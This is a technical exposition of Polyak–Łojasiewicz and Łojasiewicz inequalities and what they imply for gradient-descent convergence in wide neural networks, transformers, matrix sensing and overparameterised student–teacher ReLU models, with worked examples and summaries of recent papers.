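The function tends to infinity on both sides, but its slope tends to 1 on the right and −2 on the left. In a control problem where feedback of strength k > 0 steers a system to rest, the cost is (1 + k²)/(2k). When k is large, the slope is close to ½, so gradient flow lowers the cost by only about ¼ per unit of time. Near k = 1, the cost converges exponentially to its minimum.

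Sontag's semiglobal PL condition allows the constant to depend on the height. For every ρ > 0 there must be a constant c_ρ > 0 such that

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ c_ρ(f(x) − f*) wherever f(x) − f* ≤ ρ

Both examples satisfy it. Sontag proves that the structure theorems still hold unchanged, so a smooth semiglobal PL function on ℝⁿ is a nonlinear least-squares function, and it has only one minimiser if its set of minimisers is bounded.

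The shortest proof rescales the loss. A smooth, nonconstant function f that is bounded below is semiglobally PL exactly when there is a smooth θ from [0, ∞) onto itself, with positive derivative, such that θ(f − f*) is globally PL. The gradient of θ(f − f*) is θ'(f − f*)∇f, which points in the same direction as ∇f, so both flows follow the same paths to the same minimisers at different speeds. The theorems for θ(f − f*) therefore carry over to f.

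For f(x) = log(1 + ‖x‖²), taking θ(s) = eˢ − 1 gives θ(f(x)) = ‖x‖². Gradient flow follows straight lines to the origin on both functions, but from distance 100 it takes about 2.3 units of time to come within distance 1 on ‖x‖² and about 2,500 on f. Quadratic growth also fails globally for f, since a logarithm grows more slowly than any quadratic.

Neither half of the condition can go. The function e^(−x) has ‖∇f‖ = f, so its slope is positive at every height, but near the bottom it is much smaller than √f, and the function has no minimiser at all. Positive slope at every point above the minimum is not enough either. Boumal and colleagues give the example

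f(x, y) = (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)²

which has minimisers at (−1, 0) and (1, 2) and no other critical points. A smooth function with two separate minima usually has a saddle between them. Here it lies at infinity: along the curve y = (1 + x)/x², as x tends to zero, the loss tends to 1 and the gradient tends to zero. Semiglobal PL excludes this, because it keeps the slope away from zero on every band of heights above f*.

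### Is PL "basically" strong convexity?

Karimi and colleagues list this among the criticisms of their 2016 paper and partly agree, since a PL function behaves like a strongly convex one along its gradient flow trajectories. The rigidity theorems further support the criticism. A smooth global PL function with bounded minimisers becomes ‖y‖² after a change of coordinates, and Boumal and colleagues show that every smooth global PL function on ℝⁿ is convex along shortest paths under some other metric.

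That change of coordinates also changes the gradient, and so the speed of the algorithm. For f(x) = x² + 3sin²x, the new coordinate is y = √f(x), with a minus sign for negative x. The function becomes y², which has condition number 1, whereas κ is about 46 in the original coordinate. Gradient descent runs in the original coordinates, and using the new ones would require already knowing the minimiser. Strong convexity also allows acceleration, which PL alone does not. Ben Nejma accordingly explains that "essentially" in his title refers to topology, not optimisation.

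The theorems also require PL over the whole space, or at least at every height. The circle example satisfies PL on a ring around its minimisers, and the flow converges exponentially there. But it has a bounded, infinite set of minimisers and is not convex near any of them. This is possible because the ring has a hole. Ben Nejma shows that the uniqueness theorem still holds for PL on a smaller region if the region is contractible and the flow never leaves it. Karimi and colleagues note that standard neural network losses have critical points that are not global minima, so PL can hold only locally for these losses.

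## Why wide networks trained on squared error can satisfy the inequality

For squared error, the tangent kernel, a matrix built from the network's first derivatives, determines where in parameter space the loss satisfies PL. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue serves as the PL constant.

### From the errors to the tangent kernel

Let F(x) be the list of n outputs that a model with parameters x produces on the training data, y the list of targets, and r = F(x) − y the errors. The loss is f = ½‖r‖². By the chain rule its gradient is Jᵀr, where J is the n × m matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the m parameters. Under gradient flow the parameters move with velocity −Jᵀr. The outputs change at J times that velocity, so

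dr/dt = −JJᵀr = −Kr

where K = JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the gradients of outputs i and j. It measures how much a correction to output i also moves output j. K is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The squared length of the gradient is rᵀKr, hence

½‖∇f‖² = ½rᵀKr ≥ λ_min(K)·½‖r‖² = λ_min(K)·f

Because f* is never negative, f is at least f − f*, so PL holds with constant μ on any region where λ_min(K) stays above some μ > 0. Liu and colleagues use the name PL* for the version with f in place of f − f*. Their definition omits the factor of ½ that appears in their proof, but the constants here assume it is included. Under PL*, every critical point in the region fits the data exactly.

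Suppose two training examples have output gradients of length 1 with a dot product of 0.99, as might happen when their inputs are nearly identical. K then has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. If the two outputs have equal errors, the errors decay like e^(−1.99t). If the errors are equal in size but opposite in sign, they decay like e^(−0.01t), because correcting one output undoes most of the correction to the other.

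No bound that holds for every set of targets can be better than λ_min(K). If K has a zero eigenvalue at some x, there are targets for which r is a corresponding eigenvector. With those targets, the gradient is zero while the loss is positive, so PL* fails at x. K has rank at most m, so it is singular everywhere if the model has fewer parameters than outputs. Two identical inputs also make K singular everywhere, however many parameters the model has, because they give J two identical rows.

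For a model that is linear in its parameters, K is constant and r(t) = e^(−Kt)r(0). For a neural network, K changes during training, so a convergence proof has to show that λ_min(K) does not fall too far before the loss reaches zero.

### The same rate at an exact fit

The kernel contains only first derivatives, whereas the local theorems use the Hessian. For squared error the two are related by

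∇²f = JᵀJ + Σ r_i∇²F_i

At an exact fit every r_i is zero, so only the JᵀJ term of the Hessian remains. If Kv = λv with λ ≠ 0, multiplying by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀv) = λ(Jᵀv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of JᵀJ. The same argument with J and Jᵀ swapped gives the converse, so K and JᵀJ have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

If λ_min(K) > 0 at a solution, the positive eigenvalues of the Hessian there are the n eigenvalues of K. The Hessian is zero along the directions that J sends to zero, which by the implicit function theorem are exactly the directions tangent to the surface of solutions. This is the Morse–Bott property, with λ₊ = λ_min(K). The kernel and the Hessian therefore give the same local rate, and the loss eventually decays at least as fast as e^(−2λ_min(K)t), up to the usual ε in the rate.

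Away from an exact fit, the second term makes the loss non-convex, even near its solutions. The Hessian of ½(ab − 1)², for example, has determinant (1 − ab)(3ab − 1), which is negative whenever ab > 1. The Hessian therefore has a negative eigenvalue at points arbitrarily close to the solutions, although K is greater than 2 at those points.

### Two weights and one target

The loss ½(ab − 1)² comes from the smallest possible deep network, which has one weight in each of two layers. Here J = (b, a), so K is the single number a² + b², which is also the PL ratio found earlier. At any solution, ab = 1, so a² + b² ≥ 2ab = 2, with equality at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Near any solution, the loss therefore decays at least about as fast as e^(−4t).

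With r = ab − 1, the flow is da/dt = −rb and db/dt = −ra. The derivative of a² − b² is −2rab + 2rab = 0, so the flow conserves this difference. Write D for its value and p for the output ab. Then

K = a² + b² = √(D² + 4p²)

K therefore never falls below |D|. From (2, 1), for example, K falls from 5 to √13, so the loss decays at least as fast as e^(−7.2t) over the whole path.

The formula also settles convergence from every starting point. If D ≠ 0, K is at least |D|. If D = 0 and p starts positive, K is at least 2p or 2, whichever is smaller at the start. In both cases the flow converges exponentially to a solution. The remaining starts lie on the line a = −b, and from there the flow runs into the saddle at the origin. (With target 0 the origin is itself a solution, K vanishes there, and convergence can be slower than exponential.)

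### A ball around the starting point

There is no such formula for larger networks. Between 2020 and 2022, Liu and colleagues developed a general three-part argument, building on several earlier proofs that gradient descent can fit wide networks.

Suppose first that PL* holds with constant μ in a ball around the starting point x(0). By the length bound, a radius of ‖r(0)‖/√μ is enough for the flow to converge to an exact solution inside the ball at the full PL rate. Nobody has to assume beforehand that a solution exists. For gradient descent Liu and colleagues require the larger radius

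R = 2L_F‖r(0)‖/μ

where L_F is a bound on how fast the outputs can change with the parameters. With a small enough step η, the loss then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ημ per step. Stochastic gradient descent also converges linearly with a constant step, because at an exact fit the gradient of every single example is zero and the sampling noise disappears. The radius for success with probability 1 − δ grows like 1/δ, however.

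The next part shows that K stays well conditioned throughout the ball if it is well conditioned at the centre. J can change only as fast as the second derivatives of the outputs allow. If no output has a Hessian of norm above H in the ball, J changes by at most √n·H·R, and K = JJᵀ by at most 2L_F√n·H·R. An eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix moves by no more than the norm of the change. So if λ_0 is the smallest eigenvalue of K at the start,

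λ_min(K) ≥ λ_0 − 2L_F√n·H·R

everywhere in the ball.

Wide networks make H small, which completes the argument. The effect is already visible with h copies of the two-weight network side by side:

F = (a₁b₁ + … + a_hb_h)/√h

K is the sum of the squared weights divided by h, so random starting weights with variance 1 give K ≈ 2. The Hessian of F has norm 1/√h, so moving a distance R changes √K by at most R/√h. For example, if h = 10,000 and the flow starts with K = 2 and F = 0, so that r(0) = −1, then K is at least 1.97 in the ball of radius 0.72 around the start. The flow travels at most 1/√1.97 ≈ 0.71, so it stays in this ball. The 20,000 weights together move about 0.7, which is about 0.005 each.

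For this network the flow also conserves K² − 4F²/h, so as the output goes from 0 to 1, K rises from 2 to 2√(1 + 1/h). This final value is 2.83 for h = 1, 2.01 for h = 100 and 2.0001 for h = 10,000.

### How wide, and under what assumptions

Liu and colleagues' theorem covers networks with L hidden layers whose weights start as independent standard Gaussians, with each layer's input divided by the square root of its width. The activation functions must be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU, max(0, z), although Liu and colleagues expect the result to carry over. An appendix covers convolutional and residual networks. With high probability over the starting weights, the second derivatives of the outputs within a ball of radius R around those weights are of order R^(3L)/√width, up to logarithms. Any function whose slope stays above some ρ > 0 may follow the last layer.

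The kernel must also be positive definite at the start. Earlier work had proved this for infinitely wide networks on non-degenerate data, and a wide finite network has nearly the same kernel. Putting these together, PL* with constant μ holds in a large enough ball, and gradient descent converges linearly to an exact fit, if the narrowest hidden layer has a width of order

n / (μ^(6L+2)·(λ_0 − μ/ρ²)²)

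up to logarithms.

With no function after the last layer (ρ = 1) and μ = λ_0/2, the required width grows like n/λ_0^(6L+4), so halving λ_0 multiplies it by 1,024 for one hidden layer and by about 4 million for three. Similar inputs make λ_0 small, as in the example of two almost identical inputs. The formula treats L_F and the initial error as constants. They do not grow with the width, but they can grow with the number of examples.

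Liu and colleagues also argue that PL* should hold over most of the parameter space, wherever training starts. K is singular only where J has rank below n. Counting equations suggests these points form a set of dimension n − 1 in the m-dimensional space, so they become rarer as m − n grows. In the two-weight network, where m = 2 and n = 1, the set has dimension zero and contains only the origin.

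For example, if J is a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, a known bound puts the average logarithm of K's condition number below 2·log(m/(m − n + 1)) + 5. With n = 10,000 outputs, the bound is about 14.2 for m = 10,100 parameters and 6.4 for m = 20,000.

The counting argument is a heuristic. It fails when inputs are repeated. Even if the set where K is singular has zero volume, it has a neighbourhood of positive volume in which λ_min(K) is tiny. The common practice of initialising with small weights starts the two-weight network near the origin, inside that neighbourhood.

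When a model has slightly too few parameters for an exact fit, Liu and colleagues require the inequality only where the loss is at least some ε. Gradient descent then reduces the loss at the linear rate until it falls below ε, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) steps. This argument gives no guarantee about the loss after that.

### The objection that wide networks are linear

In the wide-network theorem, λ_min(K) stays positive because J barely changes during training. The network therefore stays close to its linearization at the starting weights, F(x(0)) + J(x(0))·(x − x(0)). Fitting this linearization is linear least squares on features fixed by the random starting weights. Real networks learn their features during training, which gives them much of their advantage over linear methods. In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025), Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and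 Bach wrote that the drawback of guaranteed convergence in this "lazy" regime is having "essentially a linear model".

A network can also be in this regime without being wide. The two-weight network started at (10, 0) has K = 100, and by the time it outputs 1, its weights are about (10.0005, 0.1) and K is about 100.02. Started at (0.1, 0.1), the same network has K rise from 0.02 to 2 while both weights grow tenfold. The objection is about runs like this second one, but it also converges exponentially. Its error falls from 0.99 to 0.001 by t ≈ 5.75, whereas a proof that used only the smallest K on the path, 0.02, would guarantee that by t ≈ 345.

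The theorem of Liu and colleagues on networks with a nonlinear last layer answers a small part of the objection. In these networks K changes substantially during training, but PL* holds because the slope of the last layer's function never falls below ρ. The network below that function is still almost linear in its parameters.

### Finite width

Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, replace the width requirement with conditions on the kernel itself. They average the loss over the n examples, which divides K by n. If the smallest eigenvalue of this scaled kernel is λ_0 at the start, and the kernel changes by at most M times the distance moved within a region of radius ρ_0, then PL holds in the region with

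μ = λ_0 − Mρ_0

as long as this is positive. The region comes from an earlier construction that needs a width of order L³ for L layers, much less than the kernel theorems ask for. That construction keeps gradient descent inside the region only when the step size shrinks over time. For a fixed step, Aich and colleagues assume that the iterates stay inside. Without a proof of this, the theorem cannot say in advance that a run will converge linearly.

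The experiments tested the conditions on networks with four hidden layers, trained on 11,982 images to tell the handwritten digits 3 and 8 apart. Each run lasted 250 steps of full-batch gradient descent. The experiments measured the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on 100 of the images, and the ratio ½‖∇f‖²/(f − f*), using the final loss in place of the unknown f*.

| Width | Step size | λ_min at the start | λ_min at the end | Distance moved | Lowest PL ratio, steps 20 to 200 |
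|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.15 | 5.1 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.062 | 0.17 | 6.9 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.148 | 0.025 | 1.87 | 4.6 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 0.148 | 0.109 | 0.16 | 14.4 |

At width 1,024, the larger step took the network out of the region where its kernel is stable, although the network still reached a similar loss. Halving the step brought it back into that region. So a step size that works at one width can violate the containment assumption at another.

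The measured ratios are far larger than the theorem's constant. The true gap is even wider than the table shows, because adding examples cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, and the theorem divides that matrix by 11,982 while the measurement divides it by 100. At width 512, λ_0 is therefore at most 0.0007, about ten thousand times smaller than the measured ratio of 6.9.

Using the final loss for f* inflates the ratio somewhat. A gap like this arises mainly because rᵀKr/‖r‖² is an average of all the eigenvalues of K, weighted by the share of the squared error along each eigenvector. When little of the error lies along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, the loss falls much faster than the rate based on λ_min(K). These runs also ended at losses around 0.05, well short of an exact fit.

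The theorem does not answer the objection, since it still requires the kernel to change little. Aich and colleagues present it only as a sufficient condition. The measured ratio also stayed positive on a small convolutional network that moved a distance of about 2.1 in training, but they could not compute the kernel at that size.

### An average along the path

Dana and colleagues follow the PL ratio along the trajectory, where its average determines the rate, instead of requiring the kernel to stay nearly constant. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in which neuron j computes max(0, ⟨w_j, x⟩) from the input x and multiplies the result by a second weight a_j.

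With n examples, 4·log(n/ε) neurons are enough for gradient flow to reach zero loss with probability at least 1 − ε. For 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, that is 47 neurons. The loss here is averaged over examples, and its long-run decay rate is at least of order 1/n. The 1/n comes from the averaging and disappears for the summed loss ½‖r‖².

The proof uses the same conservation law as the two-weight network. For each neuron, a_j² − ‖w_j‖² stays constant. Dana and colleagues assume that |a_j| is at least ‖w_j‖ at the start, which stops a_j from changing sign or, when the inequality is strict, approaching zero. When the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the PL ratio is positive as long as every example activates at least one neuron. They show that if a neuron starts active on an example and its a_j has the right sign, some neuron stays active on that example throughout training. A given neuron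 meets both conditions for a given example with probability ¼, so for n examples and p neurons, the chance that some example has no such neuron is at most n(¾)^p.

The network in this theorem need not be nearly linear. For exactly perpendicular inputs and a special initialization in which each neuron responds to its own group of examples, the squared weights grow from constant size to order √n, and the decay rate rises from order 1/n to order 1/√n. Dana and colleagues conjecture that 1/√n is typical for ordinary random initializations, and their experimental results are consistent with this.

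The main restriction is now on the data rather than the width. Random inputs are close enough to perpendicular only when their dimension is at least of order n², so 1,000 examples need roughly a million dimensions. This condition looks much stricter than necessary. In experiments with 100 dimensions, where the theorem covers on the order of 10 examples, nearly all of the trained networks fitted up to 2,900 examples, and almost none fitted 3,100 or more. Still, strongly correlated examples can prevent a fit, because the neurons may all turn in the same direction early in training. The standard initialisation in PyTorch, a widely used software library, also almost never meets the starting condition on a_j.

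### Transformers and attention

The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, combines feedforward layers with attention layers, in which each position in a text uses information from the others. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, proves an inequality for transformers with many layers, of the common type that normalises the input to each block. The main requirement is that the last feedforward block be wider than n, the total number of outputs, but all the other layers can be narrow.

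The proof turns the counting heuristic into a theorem for these architectures. GELU activations, softmax and layer normalisation are real-analytic, so the determinant of K is a real-analytic function of the parameters and the inputs. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. It is therefore enough to find a single set of inputs for which K is nonsingular, and Wang constructs one. For almost every dataset and starting point, and for all but finitely many step sizes in the allowed range, gradient descent never lands on a point where K is singular. (The theorem also permits an arbitrarily small rescaling of the layers.) At step s the loss, averaged over N examples, then satisfies

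½‖∇f‖² ≥ (μ_s/N)·f, with μ_s = λ_min(K) > 0

The constant can change from step to step, so the inequality alone does not imply that the loss goes to zero. For example, if each step multiplies the loss by 1 − 1/s² from s = 2 onwards, the loss falls at every step but never below half its starting value. Wang therefore proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point. This result still goes beyond the lazy regime, because the kernel may change freely and the allowed step size need not shrink as the widest layer grows.

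The remaining width condition is mild by the standards of kernel theorems, but for 10,000 examples with 100 outputs each, it requires a layer of more than a million units. Models trained on internet-scale text are far too narrow to meet it.

Two papers from October 2026 obtain convergence rates for attention by studying much simpler models. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, train one attention head to separate two overlapping Gaussian classes, in the limit of an infinitely long prompt. The kernel identity for squared error does not apply to their logistic loss, so they use the Hessian instead.

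The optimal parameters form two families. If the class means are not mirror images of each other, the loss near the regular part of one family has zero curvature only in directions along the solution set. The Morse–Bott property then holds there, and a gradient flow that starts close enough converges exponentially. Most of the other family has extra flat directions, and convergence there was markedly slower in the experiments.

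Gabet and colleagues also prove a result that does not require starting near the solutions. For balanced, mirror-image classes and a special start with one weight matrix at zero, the flow reaches the optimal classifier exponentially fast. The flow conserves a difference of squared weights, which keeps it from stalling, as a² − b² does for two weights.

*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, 2026) studies a one-layer attention model without softmax. Given n examples of a linear regression problem, the model outputs successive estimates of the regression weights as a chain of thought. It is trained first to copy the steps of gradient descent, and then to make each estimate as close as possible to the true weights. After the second stage, its estimates closely follow the heavy ball method, although it was never trained on that method's steps.

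Cai and Cao first prove a PL inequality in terms of certain products of weights, which give the loss a simpler form. To extend it to the weights themselves, they need the map from weights to products to be well conditioned, just as the wide-network proof needs JJᵀ to be. In the first stage they can show this only after an initial period, and the loss decays exponentially from then on. In the second stage their lower bound on the PL constant shrinks roughly like 1/t. Integrating this bound guarantees only that the loss decays like a power of t, not exponentially.

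The proofs also fix one block of weights at zero and start most of the others at zero. The experiments start from small random weights, train all of them, and use the Adam optimiser instead of gradient flow, and the trained model still matches the heavy ball method. When the first stage was skipped, running the second stage from random weights consistently led to non-finite gradients, and smaller learning rates only delayed the failure.

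## Flat minima, where convergence is slower than exponential

PL requires the slope near a minimum to be at least proportional to the square root of the remaining loss. The slope of x⁴ near its minimum is smaller than that, as it is for many models with more parameters than their task needs. A weaker inequality still gives a convergence rate at such minima, but the rate is a power of t instead of an exponential.

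### From the exponent to the rate

Suppose that near a minimum

‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c(f(x) − f*)^θ

for some c > 0. The power θ is the Łojasiewicz exponent, and PL is the case θ = ½ with c² = 2μ. Near the minimum f − f* is less than 1, so a larger θ makes the condition weaker. Exponents below ½ cannot occur near a minimum of an L-smooth function, because there ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2L(f − f*).

Write g for f(x(t)) − f*. By the energy identity, dg/dt = −‖∇f‖² ≤ −c²g^(2θ). For θ > ½ this means that g^(−(2θ−1)) grows at a rate of at least (2θ − 1)c². Integrating from 0 to t gives

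g(t) ≤ [g(0)^(−(2θ−1)) + (2θ−1)c²t]^(−1/(2θ−1))

so the loss decays at least as fast as t^(−1/(2θ−1)).

For θ < 1 the path also has finite length. The quantity g^(1−θ) falls at a rate of at least c(1 − θ) times the speed of the flow, and therefore

length ≤ g(0)^(1−θ) / (c(1−θ))

As under PL, a flow that starts close enough to the minimum converges to a single point. Its distance from that point shrinks at least as fast as t^(−(1−θ)/(2θ−1)). When θ = 1, a case that matters for losses whose minimum lies at infinity, the loss bound becomes 1/t and there is no longer a bound on the length of the path.

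| θ | Example | Loss under gradient flow | Distance to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | x² | e^(−4t) | e^(−2t) |
| 2/3 | \|x\|³ | order t^-3 | order t^-1 |
| 3/4 | x⁴ | order t^-2 | order t^(-1/2) |
| 5/6 | x⁶ | order t^(-3/2) | order t^(-1/4) |

For x⁴ the slope is 4|x|³ = 4f^(3/4), so the inequality holds with equality and the formula is exact:

f(x(t)) = 1/(x(0)^(−2) + 8t)²

From x(0) = 1, the loss reaches 10^-4 at t ≈ 12, 10^-8 at t ≈ 1,250 and 10^-12 at t ≈ 125,000. At t = 1,250 the point is still 0.01 from the minimum.

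If f is real-analytic, Łojasiewicz's theorem, in the form given by Criscitiello and Rebjock, guarantees that every critical point x̄ has a neighbourhood on which ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c|f(x) − f(x̄)|^θ for some c > 0 and θ < 1. So near a local minimum, the loss decays faster than 1/t. The theorem does not give a value for θ.

Even if f is infinitely differentiable, there may be no c > 0 and θ < 1 for which the Łojasiewicz inequality |f′| ≥ c·f^θ holds near the minimum. One example is f(x) = e^(−1/x²), with f(0) = 0. Its slope for x > 0 is 2f·(log(1/f))^(3/2), which is smaller than any positive constant times f^θ close enough to the minimum if θ < 1. Gradient flow started at x = 1 is still about 0.2 from the minimum after a million units of time, when the loss is about 2 × 10^-11.

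The Łojasiewicz inequality gives only an upper bound on the loss. Proving that convergence is slow requires the reverse inequality, ‖∇f‖ ≤ C(f − f*)^θ, along the trajectory. In several dimensions, this may hold for only some starting points.

### Two weights and target zero

Take the two-weight network again, but with target 0 instead of 1, so that

f(a, b) = ½a²b²

This is the polynomial whose minimisers, the two coordinate axes, cross at the origin, where PL fails. The flow still conserves D = a² − b², and the PL ratio a² + b² now equals

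√(D² + 8f)

Dropping D² leaves ‖∇f‖² ≥ 4√2·f^(3/2). The exponent is therefore ¾ on the whole plane, and f ≤ 1/(8t²) from every starting point.

When the weights start balanced, with |a| = |b|, D is zero and the bound is nearly exact:

f = a(0)⁴ / (2(1 + 2a(0)²t)²) ≈ 1/(8t²)

When D = 0, the flow runs along a diagonal into the origin. Otherwise, the ratio never falls below |D|, so the loss decays at least as fast as e^(−2|D|t), and the flow ends on an axis at distance √|D| from the origin.

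A small imbalance barely changes the loss at first but greatly reduces it later. From the starting point (1, 0.99), where D ≈ 0.02, the loss at t = 10 is 0.00112, compared with 0.00113 from the balanced starting point (1, 1). At t = 300, the two losses are 1.3 × 10^-9 and 1.4 × 10^-6.

Balanced starts form two lines, which have zero area, so almost every flow eventually converges exponentially. But random weights of typical size α have |D| of order α², so for α = 0.01 the exponential phase begins only after roughly 10,000 units of time.

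If the same weight w is used for both weights, the output is w² and the loss is ½w⁴. The weights are then always balanced, and gradient flow converges more slowly than exponentially from every starting point except w = 0.

### Spare columns in matrix factorisation

The same contrast appears in matrix sensing, the problem of recovering an unknown matrix M* from linear measurements of its entries. If M* is symmetric, has no negative eigenvalues and has rank r, a common model is XXᵀ, where X has k columns. Since r is usually unknown, a cautious user picks k larger than r. *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (Xiong, Ding and Du, 2023) shows that, for this model, gradient descent converges exponentially when k = r but can be slower than exponential when k > r.

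In the simplest case the measurements reveal all of M*, and the loss is half the sum of squared entries of XXᵀ − M*. Choose coordinates in which M* is diagonal with its zero eigenvalues last. Each row x_i of X that belongs to a zero eigenvalue must shrink to zero, and under gradient flow, up to the ordering of the indices,

dx_i/dt = −2(XᵀX)x_i

With k = r, the k × k matrix XᵀX is invertible near a solution, so these rows decay exponentially. With k > r, XᵀX has rank r at a solution. In the remaining k − r directions, only the shrinking rows contribute to XᵀX, so their decay slows as they shrink, as it does for the single weight w.

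Xiong and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound. From small random starts, the sum of the squared lengths of these rows eventually decreases no faster than 1/t, so the squared error is at least of order 1/t². Earlier work had proved the matching upper bound. The lower bound requires k to be at least of order (rκ)^8, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M*.

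One spare column is enough to make some starts slow. *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing* (2026) gives a 2 × 2 example with r = 1 and k = 2. If e_0 is the initial error, measured by the largest singular value, gradient descent with step η has error

1/(1/e_0 + 6ηt) ≤ e_t ≤ 1/(1/e_0 + 2ηt)

after t steps, however close to the solution it starts.

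The separate factors L and R in that example start equal. Xiong and colleagues found that separate factors F and G with different starting sizes converge exponentially, even when M* is symmetric. Here FᵀF − GᵀG corresponds to D. With F of scale α and G of scale α/3, the squared error decays like e^(−cα²t) for some constant c, if the measurements nearly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. In their simplest example, the spare column follows the two-weight recursion with target 0, and a lower bound shows that the dependence on α is unavoidable there.

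Their remedy is to change the factors once during training, when they are near a solution. Multiplying F by a suitable matrix and G by the corresponding inverse leaves the product FGᵀ unchanged and makes the imbalance large. The rate then no longer depends on α. For two weights, replacing (0.01, 0.01) with (1, 0.0001) keeps the product and raises the imbalance D from 0 to almost 1.

Many algorithms do the reverse and add a penalty that keeps the two factors balanced. For the two-weight network with target 0, the penalised loss could be

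½a²b² + (λ/4)(a² − b²)²

The loss has only one minimiser, the origin, and all its terms have degree four, so it decays like 1/t² from every starting point. The penalty is harmless at the exact rank, but it removes the fast trajectories when there are extra columns.

*Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (2021) attributes the slowdown to the PL condition, which holds when k = r but can fail when k > r. Its method restores linear convergence by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of XᵀX + δI, where δ shrinks along with the error. For ½w⁴, dividing the gradient 2w³ by w² gives 2w, so the flow converges exponentially.

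### A student with a spare neuron

Theorists often study neural networks by training a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher". Suppose the student computes the sum of max(0, ⟨w_i, x⟩) over n neurons, and the teacher has the same form with k neurons v_1, …, v_k. The inputs x are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. The population loss is half the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs, taken over the whole input distribution rather than a finite dataset.

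Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, assume that the teacher neurons are perpendicular unit vectors, which requires d ≥ k. If n = k, every Hessian eigenvalue at every global minimum is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09, so nearby flows converge exponentially. If n > k, PL fails in every neighbourhood of every global minimum at which no student neuron is zero. (The dimension must be at least 2.)

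At such a minimum each student neuron is a positive multiple of some teacher neuron, and with n > k at least two of them share a teacher. The construction pushes these two apart, one by εu and the other by −εu, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to the teacher neuron. With a single teacher neuron v of length 1, for example, the students could be

w_1 = ½v + εu,  w_2 = ½v − εu

These two vectors still add up to v. Whenever both neurons are active, the student's output is therefore exactly right, and it is also right when both are inactive. An error occurs only for inputs in a thin wedge where one neuron is active and the other is not. The wedge contains a fraction of about 4ε/π of the inputs, and the error there is of order ε. The loss is of order ε² · ε = ε³, and the gradient is of order ε · ε = ε². The closed-form expressions for Gaussian inputs give

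f ≈ 4ε³/(3π),  ‖∇f‖ ≈ 2√2·ε²/π

The PL ratio ½‖∇f‖²/f is about 3ε/π, which tends to zero as ε does. In their proof, Safran and colleagues overestimate the loss as order ε, but their conclusion is still correct.

The gradient here is proportional to f^(2/3), so the exponent is ⅔. By symmetry the flow keeps the two neurons in this form, and ε follows dε/dt ≈ −2ε²/π. Hence ε ≈ π/(2t) and

f ≈ π²/(6t³)

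A single student neuron has Hessian ½I at the solution, so its loss eventually decays like e^(−t). By t = 30 that factor is about 10^-13, while the pair's loss is still about 6 × 10^-5.

With n students and one teacher neuron, the Hessian has (n − 1)d zero eigenvalues at any such minimum. The minimisers are the ways of dividing v among the n students, and they form a set of only n − 1 dimensions, so the Morse–Bott property fails. For two students in 100 dimensions, the Hessian has 100 zero eigenvalues, but the minimisers form a line segment.

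Safran and colleagues also show that at a minimum where the student neurons divide each teacher neuron equally, the curvature is positive in most directions perpendicular to the neurons. Among these directions, it is zero only where the displacements of the students that share a teacher cancel. Few random displacements cancel like this, but the flow removes the other components exponentially fast and leaves the cancelling ones.

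### Matching bounds for one teacher neuron

Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, prove that t^-3 is typical and not a peculiarity of the symmetric pair. They study one teacher neuron v, any number n ≥ 2 of students, and small random starting weights. The dimension must be at least of order log n. With high probability, gradient descent with step η reaches a loss of at most order

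n⁴‖v‖²/(ηt)³

where t counts the steps after a short initial period. For gradient flow they also prove a lower bound of order t^-3.

Training passes through three phases. While the students are still short, each turns towards v until its angle to v is small. The students then lengthen together, and the part of v that their sum has yet to cover is multiplied by about 1 − nη/2 at each step. Once that part is small enough, the third, slow phase begins, in which the remaining error comes mainly from the small angles between the students.

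In the slow phase, the upper bound follows from a Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent ⅔:

‖∇f‖ ≥ c·f^(2/3)/(n^(2/3)‖v‖^(1/3))

The gradient bound holds once the loss is below order ‖v‖²/n^14 and every student's length lies between ‖v‖/(4n) and 4‖v‖/n. To prove it, Xu and Du compare the students with a nearby exact solution, in which each student points along v and keeps its share of the total length. The inner product of the gradient with the displacement from this solution is at least f. The displacement is at most of order f^(1/3), so the gradient is at least of order f/f^(1/3) = f^(2/3).

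Zhou and colleagues earlier compared the students with an arbitrary solution at a constant distance, which gives only ‖∇f‖ ≥ c·f and a rate of 1/t. The sharper exponent θ = ⅔ also limits how far the students move. The gradient falls like t^-2 and the remaining path has finite length, so no student drifts towards zero, where the loss is not smooth. With θ = 1 the bound on the length would grow like log t.

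To prove the lower bound, Xu and Du take the components of the students perpendicular to v and let Z be the sum of the distances between these components over all pairs of students. They show that dZ/dt ≥ −CZ², so Z is at least of order 1/t, and that the loss is at least of order Z³. With one student there are no pairs, so this argument does not apply.

With n ≥ 2, the flow still converges exponentially from some special starts, for example when all students are identical or all point along v. A random start has probability zero of being one of these. Trajectories that begin near these special cases do not stay near them, because the flow pushes the perpendicular components apart when their directions are too similar.

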